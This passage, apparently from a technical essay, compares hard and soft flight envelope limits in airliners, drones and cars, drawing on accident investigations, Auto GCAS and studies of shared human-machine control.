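| 30 s | 120 knots | 10° | Starts to move back | The aircraft reaches AlphaProt and automatic trim stops |
| 35 s | 115 knots | 11.3° | About halfway back | Alpha floor commands full thrust |
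| 40 s, if alpha floor does not act | 110 knots | 12.7° | Fully back | The aircraft reaches AlphaMax |

For the first 30 seconds, the computers hold height as the angle of attack doubles, and the pilot does not need to touch the stick. After that, the pilot must pull steadily harder to hold height, which is a sign that automatic trim has stopped. At 35 seconds the thrust takes effect, the speed stops falling, and the aircraft starts to climb if the pilot keeps pulling.

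Alpha floor may not act, because the system inhibits it in some conditions and the pilot can disconnect the automatic throttle. In that case, the stick reaches its stop at 40 seconds. To hold the aircraft up at a lower speed, the wing would need an angle beyond AlphaMax, which the protection prevents. If the pilot keeps the stick back, the speed settles near 110 knots. The shortage of thrust, which had been slowing the aircraft by 1 knot a second, now makes it descend at about 3 metres a second. The wing has not stalled and the pilot can still make gentle turns, but only more thrust will stop the descent. If the pilot releases the stick instead, the angle returns to 10 degrees and the aircraft descends at about 120 knots.

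### What the pilot no longer feels

In the first 30 seconds of that example, a conventional aircraft would have put a growing load on the pilot's arm. When such an aircraft is trimmed for 150 knots and slows to 130, the pilot has to pull harder and harder to keep the nose up. The pilot can feel from this force that speed is falling, even while looking elsewhere. If the pilot lets go, the nose drops and the aircraft regains speed.

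An Airbus in normal law automatically trims away the stick force that a pilot would otherwise feel as speed changes. The FAA notes that the flight control laws weaken another clue, the pitching that comes with a change of thrust. It says experience with earlier aircraft of this kind had shown that pilots get too little feedback when they drift below normal speeds. The design also removes the ordinary stall warning from normal operation, because the aircraft is not supposed to be able to stall.

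Part of the agency's case for an extra warning is confusing. The agency says that the limit on angle of attack is "not sufficient to prevent stall" when speed falls below the normal range, but requires elsewhere in the same document that pilots be unable to stall the aircraft by manoeuvring. It argues more convincingly that an aircraft that is slow, low and at idle thrust can hit the ground without stalling. Speeding up from 120 to 140 knots in a glide uses about 70 metres of height even without drag, and engines take time to deliver thrust.

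The FAA requires the A380 to give pilots "adequate awareness" of a low-energy state, a combination of low speed, low thrust and low height. After Boeing complained that terms like this were undefined, the agency defined "adequate awareness" as warning information that alerts the crew to unsafe conditions and lets them take corrective action.

Airbus uses a spoken warning, "SPEED SPEED SPEED", to prompt the pilot to add thrust. On the A320 it repeats every five seconds when more thrust is needed to regain a positive flight path. On the A330 and A340, its threshold depends on the flap setting, speed, deceleration, flight path angle and altitude. In the slowing example, the warning would normally sound before alpha floor acted. Airbus (2023) classes the warning as an energy protection, along with alpha floor, which adds thrust automatically.

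A spoken warning, unlike stick force, can be drowned out by other alarms. The A320's low-energy warning works only at certain flap settings, and it is suppressed during ground proximity alerts and in the last 100 feet before touchdown. The NTSB found that during Flight 1549's descent, the ground proximity system sounded repeatedly and the low-energy warning never sounded. Although the captain had no thrust to add, the warning might have prompted him to lower the nose earlier and keep more speed for the touchdown. It would, however, have competed with the other cockpit alarms.

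Pilots also lose track of how much control remains. Suppose damage to one wing makes an aircraft roll left. With the stick neutral, the computers hold the roll rate at zero by deflecting the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that control roll. If the ailerons can move 25 degrees and it takes 20 to keep the wings level, only 5 degrees remain for rolling right. The pilot sees level wings and a centred stick, just as on an undamaged aircraft, whereas with mechanical controls the pilot would be holding the wheel most of the way to the right.

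The FAA's control-surface awareness requirement covers this case. The aircraft must give the crew a suitable indication when control surfaces, without a crew command, come so close to their limits that the crew must take specific action to keep flying safely. An existing display is acceptable if it is adequate. A simple alarm at full deflection would be unsuitable because pilots use full deflection on purpose when rolling quickly and would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

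Boeing asked the FAA to exclude deflections that the autopilot commands. The agency refused because the autopilot can drive a surface to its limit with no input from the pilots. It also declined to exempt aircraft on which the autopilot moves the pilots' controls. Such movement may reduce the mismatch between the positions of the controls and the surfaces, but the crew still has to know when the surfaces are near the limits of their travel.

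These requirements replace a continuous physical cue with displays and alarms. An alarm can combine several measurements, as the low-energy warning does, but it sounds only past a threshold. A growing stick force lets the pilot feel a trend from the start.

### The same pattern in a drone autopilot

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones and ground robots. In its usual mode for beginners, described in PX4's *Position Mode (Multicopter)*, the pilot's sticks command horizontal acceleration and vertical speed, not individual motors. When the stick is fully deflected, the drone first accelerates at a set maximum, then less and less until it reaches its maximum horizontal speed. When the pilot centres the sticks, the drone brakes, levels itself and holds its position against the wind.

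A multicopter accelerates sideways by tilting its thrust, so limiting its acceleration also limits its tilt. In still air, an acceleration of *a* requires a tilt of arctan(*a*/*g*), which is 17 degrees at 3 m/s² and 27 degrees at 5 m/s². Wind adds to the tilt, so a separate limit on the angle is still necessary.

Vertical speed is capped separately, by default at 3 metres a second for climbing and 1 metre a second for descending. The descent cap starts to tighten below a height of 10 metres and is 0.7 metres a second below 5 metres. Software can also enforce a height ceiling by limiting the vertical speed command. If a drone climbing at 3 metres a second can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so the software has to start reducing the climb rate at least that far below the ceiling.

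PX4's *Position Slow Mode (Multicopter)* lowers the maximum speed by rescaling the stick, so that full deflection requests the new maximum. This also gives the pilot finer control near obstacles. Cutting off requests above the new maximum would be simpler, but most of the stick's travel might then have no effect. PX4's *MC Setpoint Tuning (Trajectory Generator)* describes a smoothing option that guarantees limits on both acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This option suits filming and carrying cargo but may be too slow for racing.

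As on the Airbus, releasing the stick can have different effects. PX4 version 1.17 added Altitude Cruise, a mode in which the drone keeps its tilt and heading when the pilot lets go, so it continues at a steady speed. This saves effort on a long flight, but the pilot can no longer stop the drone simply by releasing the stick. The release notes warn of fly-aways if the user turns off the response to a lost control signal without setting up another safeguard.

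Commands can also come from another computer. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* lists the types PX4 accepts, from highest to lowest level: position, velocity, acceleration, attitude, rotation rate, thrust and torque, and direct motor outputs. The type determines where the command enters the chain of controllers, and PX4 switches off the controllers above that point. Position commands need a valid position estimate, and velocity and acceleration commands need a valid velocity estimate. Attitude and lower-level commands need neither, so they can still be used when satellite positioning fails.

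Lower-level commands receive less protection. Thrust, torque and motor commands bypass all of PX4's internal control loops. According to the documentation, they require great care, and on ground robots direct actuator commands skip any limits on steering rate and acceleration. An engineer who connects a new controller to a drone therefore decides how much protection the drone will have by choosing what kind of command the controller sends. The autopilot still controls attitude and motors when it receives a velocity command, but has almost nothing left to limit when it receives a motor command.

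The loss of feel also occurs with drones. Suppose a drone needs 15 degrees of tilt to hold its position in a wind of 10 metres a second. Drag grows with the square of the wind speed, so at 15 metres a second the drone needs about 31 degrees. If its tilt limit is 35 degrees, it starts to drift at about 16 metres a second. The sticks are centred throughout, and a pilot who watches only the drone's position sees no change until it begins to move.

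## Choosing between hard and soft limits

The Boeing 777 is fly-by-wire, like the Airbus airliners, but its pilots have a conventional column, wheel and rudder pedals. It keeps the control forces that Airbus's normal law trims away, and uses them to mark its limits. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by one of the company's engineers, describes limits that discourage the pilot from exceeding them but do not prevent it. Bartley uses the term "envelope protection" only for soft limits of this kind and calls hard ones "envelope limiting".

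If a 777 pilot tries to roll past a set bank angle, a device called a backdrive actuator pushes the control wheel the other way, so turning it further takes much more force. A pilot who pushes hard enough to overcome the actuator can still roll the plane further.

The 777 limits low speed through its pitch control. It blends pitch rate and load factor much as the A330 does, but adds a term that raises or lowers the nose to return the aircraft to a reference speed. The pilot sets that speed with the trim switches, and the computers keep it between a set minimum and the maximum operating speed. To fly slower than the minimum, the pilot has to hold the column back against a much larger force. If the pilot lets go, the nose drops and the aircraft speeds up.

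The pilot can also disconnect the main flight computers with a switch on the overhead panel. The aircraft then enters a fallback mode in which the controls command the surfaces directly, with no envelope protection. The switch is better suited to handling a computer fault than to avoiding a ridge ahead, because the pilot must take a hand off the controls to use it and loses every protection at once.

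### The same pull with each kind of limit

Suppose two airliners approach the same ridge at 1.8 times their stalling speed. Each has a structural limit of 2.5 g, but at that speed its wings can produce 3.24 g (1.8²). Both pilots pull back on the controls as hard as they can.

| Moment | Hard limit, as on an Airbus | Soft limit, as on the 777 |
|---|---|---|
| The pull begins | The stick goes straight to its rear stop | The column grows heavier as the pilot pulls |
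| The load reaches 2.5 g | The load stays there | The load keeps rising if the pilot pulls harder |
| The aircraft slows towards the stall | The angle of attack stops at AlphaMax | Warnings sound and the column becomes much heavier, but the pilot can still stall the aircraft |

At 3.24 g, the second aircraft accelerates upwards at 2.24 g, compared with 1.5 g for the first. After three seconds it has risen about 99 metres instead of 66, ignoring the time both take to pitch up. The extra 33 metres might be enough to clear the ridge.

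This advantage depends on a prompt pull. Let t be the time left before the ridge, n_h the hard limit and n_s the load factor that the other pilot reaches. The two aircraft arrive at the same height if the second pilot starts pulling later by

t × (1 − √((n_h − 1)/(n_s − 1)))

which is about 0.55 seconds here. If the pilot hesitates for longer than that, the aircraft with the hard limit crosses the ridge higher.

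The extra load is also available only above about 1.58 (the square root of 2.5) times the stalling speed, because at lower speeds the aircraft stalls before reaching that load.

### The case for hard limits

In *Safety in Avionics*, Evans (1999) asked representatives of both sides about the dispute. John Lauber, head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued that few pilots come near 2.5 g in training, so they should not have to find that limit for the first time in an emergency. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a career. With a hard limit, such a pilot can pull the stick fully back at once. According to Evans, the aircraft then loses less height than it would under manual control, and in most collisions with terrain 100 feet is the difference between surviving and dying.

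That figure could equally support the other side, because 100 feet is about the height that the 3.24 g pull gained over the ridge. The argument for the hard limit therefore depends on how pilots behave without one. If they tend to pull hesitantly at first, as Albright claims in summarizing the Airbus manual, the hard limit gives better results on average, even though a perfect pilot could do better without it.

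Hard limits also protect an aircraft from a startled pilot, who may pull or push far harder than the situation requires. A computer that receives only the stick's position cannot distinguish this reaction from a deliberate choice to exceed the limit, so it blocks both. A soft limit that makes the column heavier would deter some startled pilots and still let others exceed the limit deliberately, but a frightened person may respond to resistance by pulling harder.

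### The case for soft limits

Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who ran aircraft evaluation programmes for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told Evans that pilots might need performance beyond the programmed limits, for example after an upset in severe wake turbulence. Designers cannot foresee every emergency, and Lauber conceded that Airbus's designers probably had not. Rogers pointed out that Airbus's software contains a special control law for abnormal attitudes, which shows that its designers expected an aircraft to leave the envelope occasionally. The FAA had a similar concern and, at Boeing's request, added a paragraph on recovery from abnormal attitudes to its conditions for the A380.

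A soft limit helps in an unforeseen emergency only if the pilot must exceed the limit to escape and recognises this in time. Airbus found in its research for the A380 that pilots rarely if ever use the excess capacity to avoid collisions, which suggests that such cases are uncommon. But a soft limit can still prevent more deaths than it causes if mistakes beyond the limit are even rarer. Designers would have to compare the number of accidents that pilots avoid by exceeding the limit with the number they cause by exceeding it. The FAA's summary of the research covers only the first number.

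Rogers also argued that hitting the ground does more harm to an aircraft's structure than overloading it. An airliner with a 2.5 g limit has to withstand 1.5 times that load, or 3.75 g, so a pilot certain that a 2.5 g pull-up will not clear a ridge should accept 3 g. Few pilots would be that certain. A pilot who sees a hillside through broken cloud cannot easily tell whether 2.5 g will clear it, and an overload that breaks the tail can cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

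As a compromise, Rogers proposed a button on the sidestick that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with a second. The pilot would still have 2.5 g immediately, so the button would avoid the problem of hesitation in the ridge example. Lauber replied that another half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that Airbus had no data for designing training or procedures for the button. The first objection is weak, because a designer could raise the load limit and leave the limit on angle of attack in place. The second is harder to answer, because pilots would use the button perhaps once in many thousands of careers. Training would have to teach them when to press it, and a wrong decision could damage a sound aircraft.

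### China Airlines 006

Supporters of soft limits often cite the China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell from 41,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) traces the upset to the loss of power in the outer right engine. The autopilot held altitude, so the aircraft slowed and needed more and more roll control to counter the uneven thrust. The autopilot could turn the control wheel no further than 22.9 degrees, and neither it nor the captain used the rudder. The aircraft rolled to the right and, after the captain disconnected the autopilot, kept rolling through a full turn, with its nose almost 70 degrees below the horizon.

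The crew stabilised the aircraft at 9,500 feet. On the way down, the flight recorder recorded peaks of 4.8 g and 5.1 g, about twice the load that an Airbus would have allowed. Accounts of the accident often give a higher estimate of 5.5 g, and the recorder did lose data during parts of the descent. The loads tore off the outer part of the tailplane on both sides and permanently bent the wingtips up by two or three inches. The aircraft landed safely in San Francisco, with two of the 274 people aboard seriously injured.

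A 2.5 g limit would have prevented both peaks, but it might not have doomed the aircraft. An aircraft pulling out of a dive at constant speed V and load factor n loses a height of

(V²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

where γ is the initial dive angle and ln the natural logarithm. From a 60-degree dive at 250 metres a second, a 5 g pull-out takes about 2,500 feet and a 2.5 g pull-out about 6,000. The second figure is somewhat optimistic, because the aircraft would gain more speed during the longer recovery. The 5.1 g peak came at 19,083 feet, where an aircraft in such a dive would have had room for either manoeuvre. At 5,000 feet, only the harder pull would have saved it.

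The accident is also poor evidence that pilots know when to exceed a limit. The aircraft was in cloud during both peaks. The captain did not know its attitude, and the first officer believed that their attitude displays had failed. At one stage the airspeed fell below 110 knots, compared with a level-flight stalling speed of about 155. The captain began to regain control after the aircraft left the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. It was then passing 180 knots, where the wings could produce only about 1.35 g, so a 2.5 g limit would not have interfered at that point.

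Airbus responds that its aircraft would not have reached the dive. Lauber told Evans that an A340 in the same situation would have descended to keep its speed. Limits on pitch and bank would also have opposed the roll, and the 747 had unused roll control, since the recorder later showed the wheel turned as far as 59 degrees. But preventing the upset did not require hard limits. Bartley explains that the 777's computers apply rudder automatically when the thrust of the two engines differs by more than about 10% of their rated thrust. This would have countered the thrust imbalance that started the roll.

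### American 587 and US Airways 1549

A pilot's reaction can destroy a sound aircraft. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) examines the loss of American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, at Belle Harbor, New York, on 12 November 2001. The aircraft had met the wake of another airliner, the kind of event for which Rogers wanted an override. The pilot flying responded with excessive, alternating rudder inputs that broke off the tail fin, and everyone aboard died.

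Alternating rudder inputs are dangerous because the load on the fin depends on both the rudder's angle and the direction of the oncoming air. When a pilot presses the left pedal, the rudder pushes the tail to the right and the nose swings left. Air then strikes the fin from the right and pushes it back to the left, partly cancelling the rudder's force. If the pilot now presses the right pedal, the rudder also pushes the fin to the left, and the two forces add. A rudder deflection that is harmless when applied in straight flight can therefore overload the fin after a reversal, so limiting the rudder's angle alone may not protect it.

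A hard limit on fin load that accounted for the aircraft's sideways motion could have prevented the accident. The limits that Airbus introduced on the A320 might not have prevented it, because according to the NTSB they cover pitch and roll, and the rudder control is a conventional system. A pedal that became much heavier might also have deterred the pilot. The accident therefore supports protecting the fin, but does not show that the limit must be hard.

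Just before US Airways Flight 1549 touched the Hudson River, the A320's envelope protection prevented the wing from producing some of its available lift. According to the NTSB, the captain had pulled the stick fully back, but the angle of attack at touchdown was about 3.5 degrees below the maximum of 17.5 degrees for the aircraft's weight and flap setting. The NTSB also writes that the aircraft gave the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at the time. Both findings can be true only if "maximum performance" means the most the control laws would allow.

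A rough calculation suggests that the unused angle could have mattered. If lift is proportional to the angle above −4 degrees, as in the slowing aircraft described earlier, going from 14 to 17.5 degrees increases lift by about a fifth. Over the final second, that would have cut the descent rate by about 2 metres a second. The descent rate was 750 feet a minute, or 3.8 metres a second, according to a performance study quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum. The real reduction would have been smaller, because lift grows more slowly near the stall and the aircraft needed time to pitch up.

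The aircraft never reached the hard limit, so the limit did not restrain it. A damping term that acts below the limit weakened the captain's input, and an aircraft with soft limits could contain the same term. Without any protection, the captain could have used the remaining angle of attack, but would have had to find it by feel while landing on water without engines. A stall at that height would have dropped the aircraft. The manoeuvre was difficult in any case. Pilots who tried it in a simulator met the touchdown targets once in 12 attempts, although they knew what was coming.

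### Accident rates and simulator trials

Three accidents are too few to show which kind of limit saves more lives. Airbus reports an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents, based on far more flying, but does not explain how it calculated the figure. If better displays, engines and training had halved the accident rate, protection would have had to prevent 78% of the remaining accidents to reach 89%, or only 45% if those improvements had cut the rate by 80%.

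The figure is also weak evidence about hard limits, because Airbus counts the 777 and 787 among the aircraft with envelope protection. A fairer test would compare aircraft with hard and soft limits over the same years, on similar routes and with similarly trained crews. It would also have to separate accidents in which the protection was working from those in which it had failed. Fatal loss-of-control accidents are so rare in modern airliners that one more crash in either group could change the result.

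Official bodies have accepted both designs. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new aircraft, asks manufacturers to include protection against stalls, excessive bank and uneven thrust, "using hard or soft limits". Boeing complained that the FAA allowed a higher failure rate for the A380's overspeed protection systems than for the 777's. The FAA replied that the A380 alerts its pilots to such failures, and that it considered the overall protection essentially the same on both aircraft.

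Simulator trials can create emergencies that are too rare to study in service. In *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues note that the protection's actions "are not always clear to pilots". They had professional pilots fly an A320 model with stick forces that showed how close the aircraft was to its limits. This setup tests whether feeling the limits helps pilots understand a protected aircraft better. It leaves open whether pilots should be able to exceed them.

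*Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* reports on a later design, which 36 private pilots flew through a difficult vertical profile and a windshear, a sudden change in the wind. An earlier version, which used stick vibrations as the cue, showed some promise for training but did not improve the measured results the first time pilots met an emergency. This should concern designers of soft limits, which protect only pilots who respond correctly to the cue, possibly on their first encounter with it. A steadily rising force may be easier to understand than a vibration, but designers should test it on pilots who have not practised with it.

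### When each kind of limit is appropriate

A short emergency favours a hard limit. With three seconds to go, the pilot in the ridge example could delay for only about half a second. With 20 seconds, the pilot could delay for more than three and a half, long enough to look at the instruments and decide whether to exceed 2.5 g.

A hard limit also needs reliable sensing, because the pilot cannot override it when a sensor is wrong. This is the main argument for a soft limit on angle of attack. Going beyond the true stall angle gains no lift, so the pilot loses almost nothing to a hard limit when the measurement is right. But if a faulty vane triggers the protection, being able to overpower it could save the aircraft.

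The damage from exceeding a limit can be slight or catastrophic. The 747's bent wings were still within the manufacturer's tolerances, whereas a pilot cannot recover from a broken fin or a stall close to the ground. A designer could therefore let the pilot exceed 2.5 g by overcoming a strong resisting force, and set a hard limit below 3.75 g, the load at which the structure might fail. The hard limit would need to leave a margin for gusts, which add to the load the pilot has commanded.

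Finally, an operator may have information that the machine lacks. A pilot can see a new mast that is missing from the terrain database, and a drone operator may have to cross the edge of a permitted area to avoid a helicopter. This is a reason to make limits on load factor or position soft. The operator rarely has such an advantage with angle of attack, which a pilot cannot see and the aircraft measures directly. An airliner with good sensors could reasonably combine a hard limit on angle of attack with a soft limit on load factor, though neither the A380 nor the 777 does so.

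## Choosing partial automation instead

One way to divide control between an operator and a machine is to put hard or soft limits on every command. Another is partial automation, in which the machine does part of the task, or takes over part of the time, and the operator does the rest. Four common forms compare with continuous enforcement as follows.

| Method | Who acts | When | How the operator overrides it | How it can fail |
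|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous enforcement | The operator commands, and the computer removes any excess | Whenever a command would cross a limit | By pushing harder if the limit is soft; not at all if it is hard | A false measurement blocks a safe command |
| Warning only | The operator | After the warning | By ignoring it | The operator reacts too late, or no longer trusts the warning |
| Force feedback | The operator, against a force on the control | As a limit approaches | By pushing harder | The operator misreads the force or overpowers a correct one |
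| Blending | Both | All the time | By commanding more strongly or reducing the machine's share | Two safe commands combine into a dangerous one |
| Temporary takeover | The machine | For a few seconds, when a prediction shows that time is running out | By cancelling the manoeuvre | The prediction misses a hazard or reports one that is not there |

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects in time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

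A warning that tells the pilot to pull up is close to level 4. Envelope protection is harder to place, because the pilot of an A320 has level 1 control of pitch until they command more than the limit allows, and something like level 10 applies to the excess. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A warning automates the first two and leaves the others to the operator, while a takeover automates all four for a few seconds.

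### Warnings and the time they need

A warning has to come early enough for a person to notice, understand and respond to it. Suppose a fighter is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second, losing 177 metres of height every second. It takes 1.5 seconds to roll upright and descends 265 metres in that time. It then descends about 450 metres more during a 5 g pull-out, by the formula used earlier for the China Airlines dive. An automatic recovery could therefore begin as late as 715 metres above the ground, four seconds before impact. If the pilot needs three seconds to react, a warning has to sound at about 1,250 metres.

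Those extra 530 metres cause unnecessary warnings in ordinary flying. A pilot who intends to start the recovery at 1,000 metres is in no danger but hears the warning on every dive. Sounding it later would be too late for slower pilots to recover, but keeping it early teaches all pilots that it usually means nothing.

Rare hazards make this worse. If a real emergency occurs once in 10,000 flight hours and the warning sounds falsely once in 1,000, ten of every eleven warnings are false. Drivers annoyed by such warnings may switch the system off. *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies – Are They Used?* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports on cars brought to dealerships for service. Systems that warn of or brake for a collision ahead were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only 51%. Drivers drift over lane markings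 far more often than they nearly hit the car in front, which may explain much of the difference.

A false warning does little direct harm because it moves no control surface and applies no brake. Warnings therefore suit hazards that sensors detect poorly but a person can check at a glance, though they can't help an unconscious pilot.

### Force on the control

The operator feels a force on the stick in the hand giving the command, so the force can show both that a limit is near and which way to move. The 777's control column does this in service. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016) tried a version for an aircraft with a sidestick in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*. Their stick grew stiffer as the aircraft approached its minimum speed and vibrated if the aircraft slowed further. The software also predicted speed and load factor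 a short time ahead, allowing for the pilot's thinking time, and stiffened the stick earlier if the prediction crossed a limit.

Seven airline pilots, averaging about 9,700 flight hours, flew an A320-type model in a moving simulator. They flew once with conventional protection and once with three additions: the forces on the stick, new markings on the main flight display, and hard limits that the computer updated as the aircraft's condition changed. In one scenario, ice built up on the wings during an approach and lowered the true stall angle below the conventional system's fixed limit. With the additions, the pilots kept larger margins in angle of attack, speed and bank, and moved the stick more slowly. In the other scenario, a violent downdraught near Nice, the measured results did not differ between the two systems. The pilots had drilled a recovery procedure for windshear and followed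 it whatever the stick or display indicated.

The icing result can't be attributed to the forces, because the updated hard limits alone could have produced much of it. The pilots ranked the speed limit on the display as more useful than the same limit on the stick. They also rated whether they had felt they were fighting the controls, on a scale where 10 meant not at all. The average for the icing flights was 7.25, but the scores varied widely.

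As with the 777's soft limits, a pilot who pushes hard enough can override a stick force used alone, whether or not the sensor reading that triggered it is correct.

### Speed limits in cars

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is the most widespread attempt to give ordinary drivers a limit they can override. The European Union has required it in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The car gets the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. When the car exceeds the limit, it responds with a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back or an automatic reduction in engine power, depending on which the manufacturer has chosen.

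All of these designs let the driver exceed the limit or switch the system off, though it comes back on the next time the car starts. One reason to let drivers override the system is that its data can be wrong. If a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway and its camera picks up a 50 km/h sign on the exit road, a hard limit would slow the car sharply in fast traffic.

This freedom can reduce the safety benefit. Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, predicted that if no car in Britain could exceed the speed limit, injury accidents would fall by 20% and fatal ones by 37%. The prediction does not apply to a system that drivers can override, because the drivers who cause most of the danger may be the first to override it. Jamson (2006), in *Would Those Who Need ISA, Use It?*, studied a voluntary system and found that drivers who were more inclined to speed were less likely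 to use it.

Drivers in the United States, which has no such rule, seem to have a similar limit to what they will accept. In a 2024 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, more than 60% of drivers said they would accept a warning when they broke the speed limit, but only about half would accept a stiffer pedal or an automatic restriction. They were answering about a hypothetical car, and may behave differently after a month of living with the warnings. Crash statistics from Europe cannot yet resolve the question, because cars sold since July 2024 are a small part of the traffic and also have newer brakes and emergency systems than the cars around them.

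### Blending two commands

In blending, the machine works out its own command and mixes it with the operator's:

u = (1 − k) u_operator + k u_machine

where k is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. With k at 0 the operator has full control, and with k at 1 the machine does. Blending appeals to designers of remote-controlled robot arms, since the operator can supply the general intention while the machine tidies up the aim.

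The operator cannot easily overrule the machine. Suppose k, the machine's share of the blended command, is 0.5 and the machine steers 10 degrees right. To steer 10 degrees left, the operator has to request 30 degrees left, because the average of 30 left and 10 right is 10 left. If the control stops at 20 degrees, the operator cannot make that turn. Many systems therefore vary k, usually by lowering it when the two commands disagree.

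A more serious fault appears even when neither party makes a mistake. A vehicle is heading straight for a post 20 metres away, and has to pass at least 2 metres to one side of its centre. A change of heading of about 5.7 degrees either way is enough. The operator steers 10 degrees left and the machine 10 degrees right, so both commands are safe and would clear the post by a comfortable distance. With k at 0.5, the vehicle drives straight into it. The collision does not need an even split:

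| Machine's share, k | Blended heading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8° left | Passes on the left |
| 0.3 | 4° left | Hits the post |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Hits the post |
| 0.7 | 4° right | Hits the post |
| 0.9 | 8° right | Passes on the right |

Any share between about 0.21 and 0.79 leads to a collision, because the safe headings form two groups with a gap between them, and a weighted average of one heading from each group can fall in the gap. Such a set is called non-convex. When the safe commands form an unbroken range, as with load factors between −1 g and 2.5 g, the average of two safe commands is always safe.

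The check has to come after blending, because each command passes on its own. With k at 0.3, a filter at that point would move the heading from 4 degrees left to 5.7 degrees left, and the vehicle would pass on the side the operator wanted. With k at exactly 0.5, the safe headings on either side are equally close. The filter then has to choose one side and keep to it, because switching back and forth would bring the vehicle steadily closer to the post.

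*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki et al., 2026) applies this remedy to a robot arm with seven joints. The operator and an automatic guide each propose a position and orientation for the hand, and the software blends the two. BarrierIK, an inverse kinematics solver, then works out which joint angles will put the hand there, while limiting how fast any part of the arm may approach an obstacle. The limit tightens as the gap closes. A filter that checked only the hand would miss some collisions, such as the elbow hitting a shelf while the hand is in free space.

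BarrierIK was compared with a solver that ignored obstacles and another that penalized closeness to them but weighed that penalty against accurate tracking. In simulation, the arm followed a path through a shelf-like frame, deliberately drawn to cut into the frame's edges. The arm averaged 44 collisions when the solver ignored obstacles, 19 with the penalty and 17 with BarrierIK. With slowly moving obstacles the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1, so BarrierIK did no better than the penalty on collision count. Its contacts were shorter and shallower in both scenes. BarrierIK still allowed some collisions because it corrects the arm in discrete steps and approximates the geometry at each one.

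Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket, using each solver with and without blending. For the two solvers without BarrierIK, blending increased collisions, as one would expect from the post example in a cluttered scene. Blending with BarrierIK led to fewer collisions, but BarrierIK without blending had the fewest. Participants tended to prefer either no help or blending with BarrierIK. The differences in their workload and control ratings were not statistically significant.

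These results give a designer whose main concern is safety little reason to choose blending. A filter can correct blending's worst fault, but in this task filtering the operator's own command was at least as safe. Blending is therefore worth using only if it makes the task quicker or easier.

### Taking over for a few seconds

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 takes control from the pilot only when a crash is close. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The causes include disorientation and fixation on a target, where a warning helps little, and loss of consciousness under high g, where it doesn't help at all.

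The system uses the aircraft's position and motion, a model of its performance, and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would take during a recovery. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system activates when that predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

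Fighter pilots often fly low and steeply on purpose, and they can tolerate the system because it acts at the last moment. In the dive described earlier, it could wait until 715 metres plus a margin for error. Nearly every pilot who meant to recover would have started by then. But because the system acts so late, an error in the map or the predicted recovery leaves little room for a second attempt.

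The recovery starts without any action from the pilot, who can override it or add to it. The student who lost consciousness over Arizona, described earlier, woke during the automatic recovery and added to the pull.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in separate F-16 crashes into the ground or sea that November and December. Lockheed Martin now counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three F-22s saved, one flown by a pilot who became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

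A count of saves omits crashes that the system failed to prevent, and it may include a few dives from which the pilot would have recovered anyway. The second problem hardly applies to the several saves in which the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two of these over Nevada in 2020, less than six months apart. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, states in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from this type of accident. That figure describes the system's capability rather than its record in service.

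Other services have found the record convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

A takeover needs a recovery manoeuvre that works from almost any starting point. A fighter can nearly always get away from the ground by rolling upright and pulling up. A car about to hit something has no such manoeuvre, because braking may be wrong if a lorry is close behind, and swerving may be wrong if a cyclist is alongside. Continuous enforcement avoids part of this difficulty by making small corrections early, while several safe commands are still available.

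### Minimal intervention with 66 participants

Most experiments on these methods are small. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) tested continuous enforcement against no help with 66 participants. They used a joystick to steer a small robot through a simulated maze with five rectangular obstacles. They had to reach a series of goals as quickly as possible, and slow down at each one for it to count. The joystick set the robot's acceleration, so the robot kept drifting after the participant let go.

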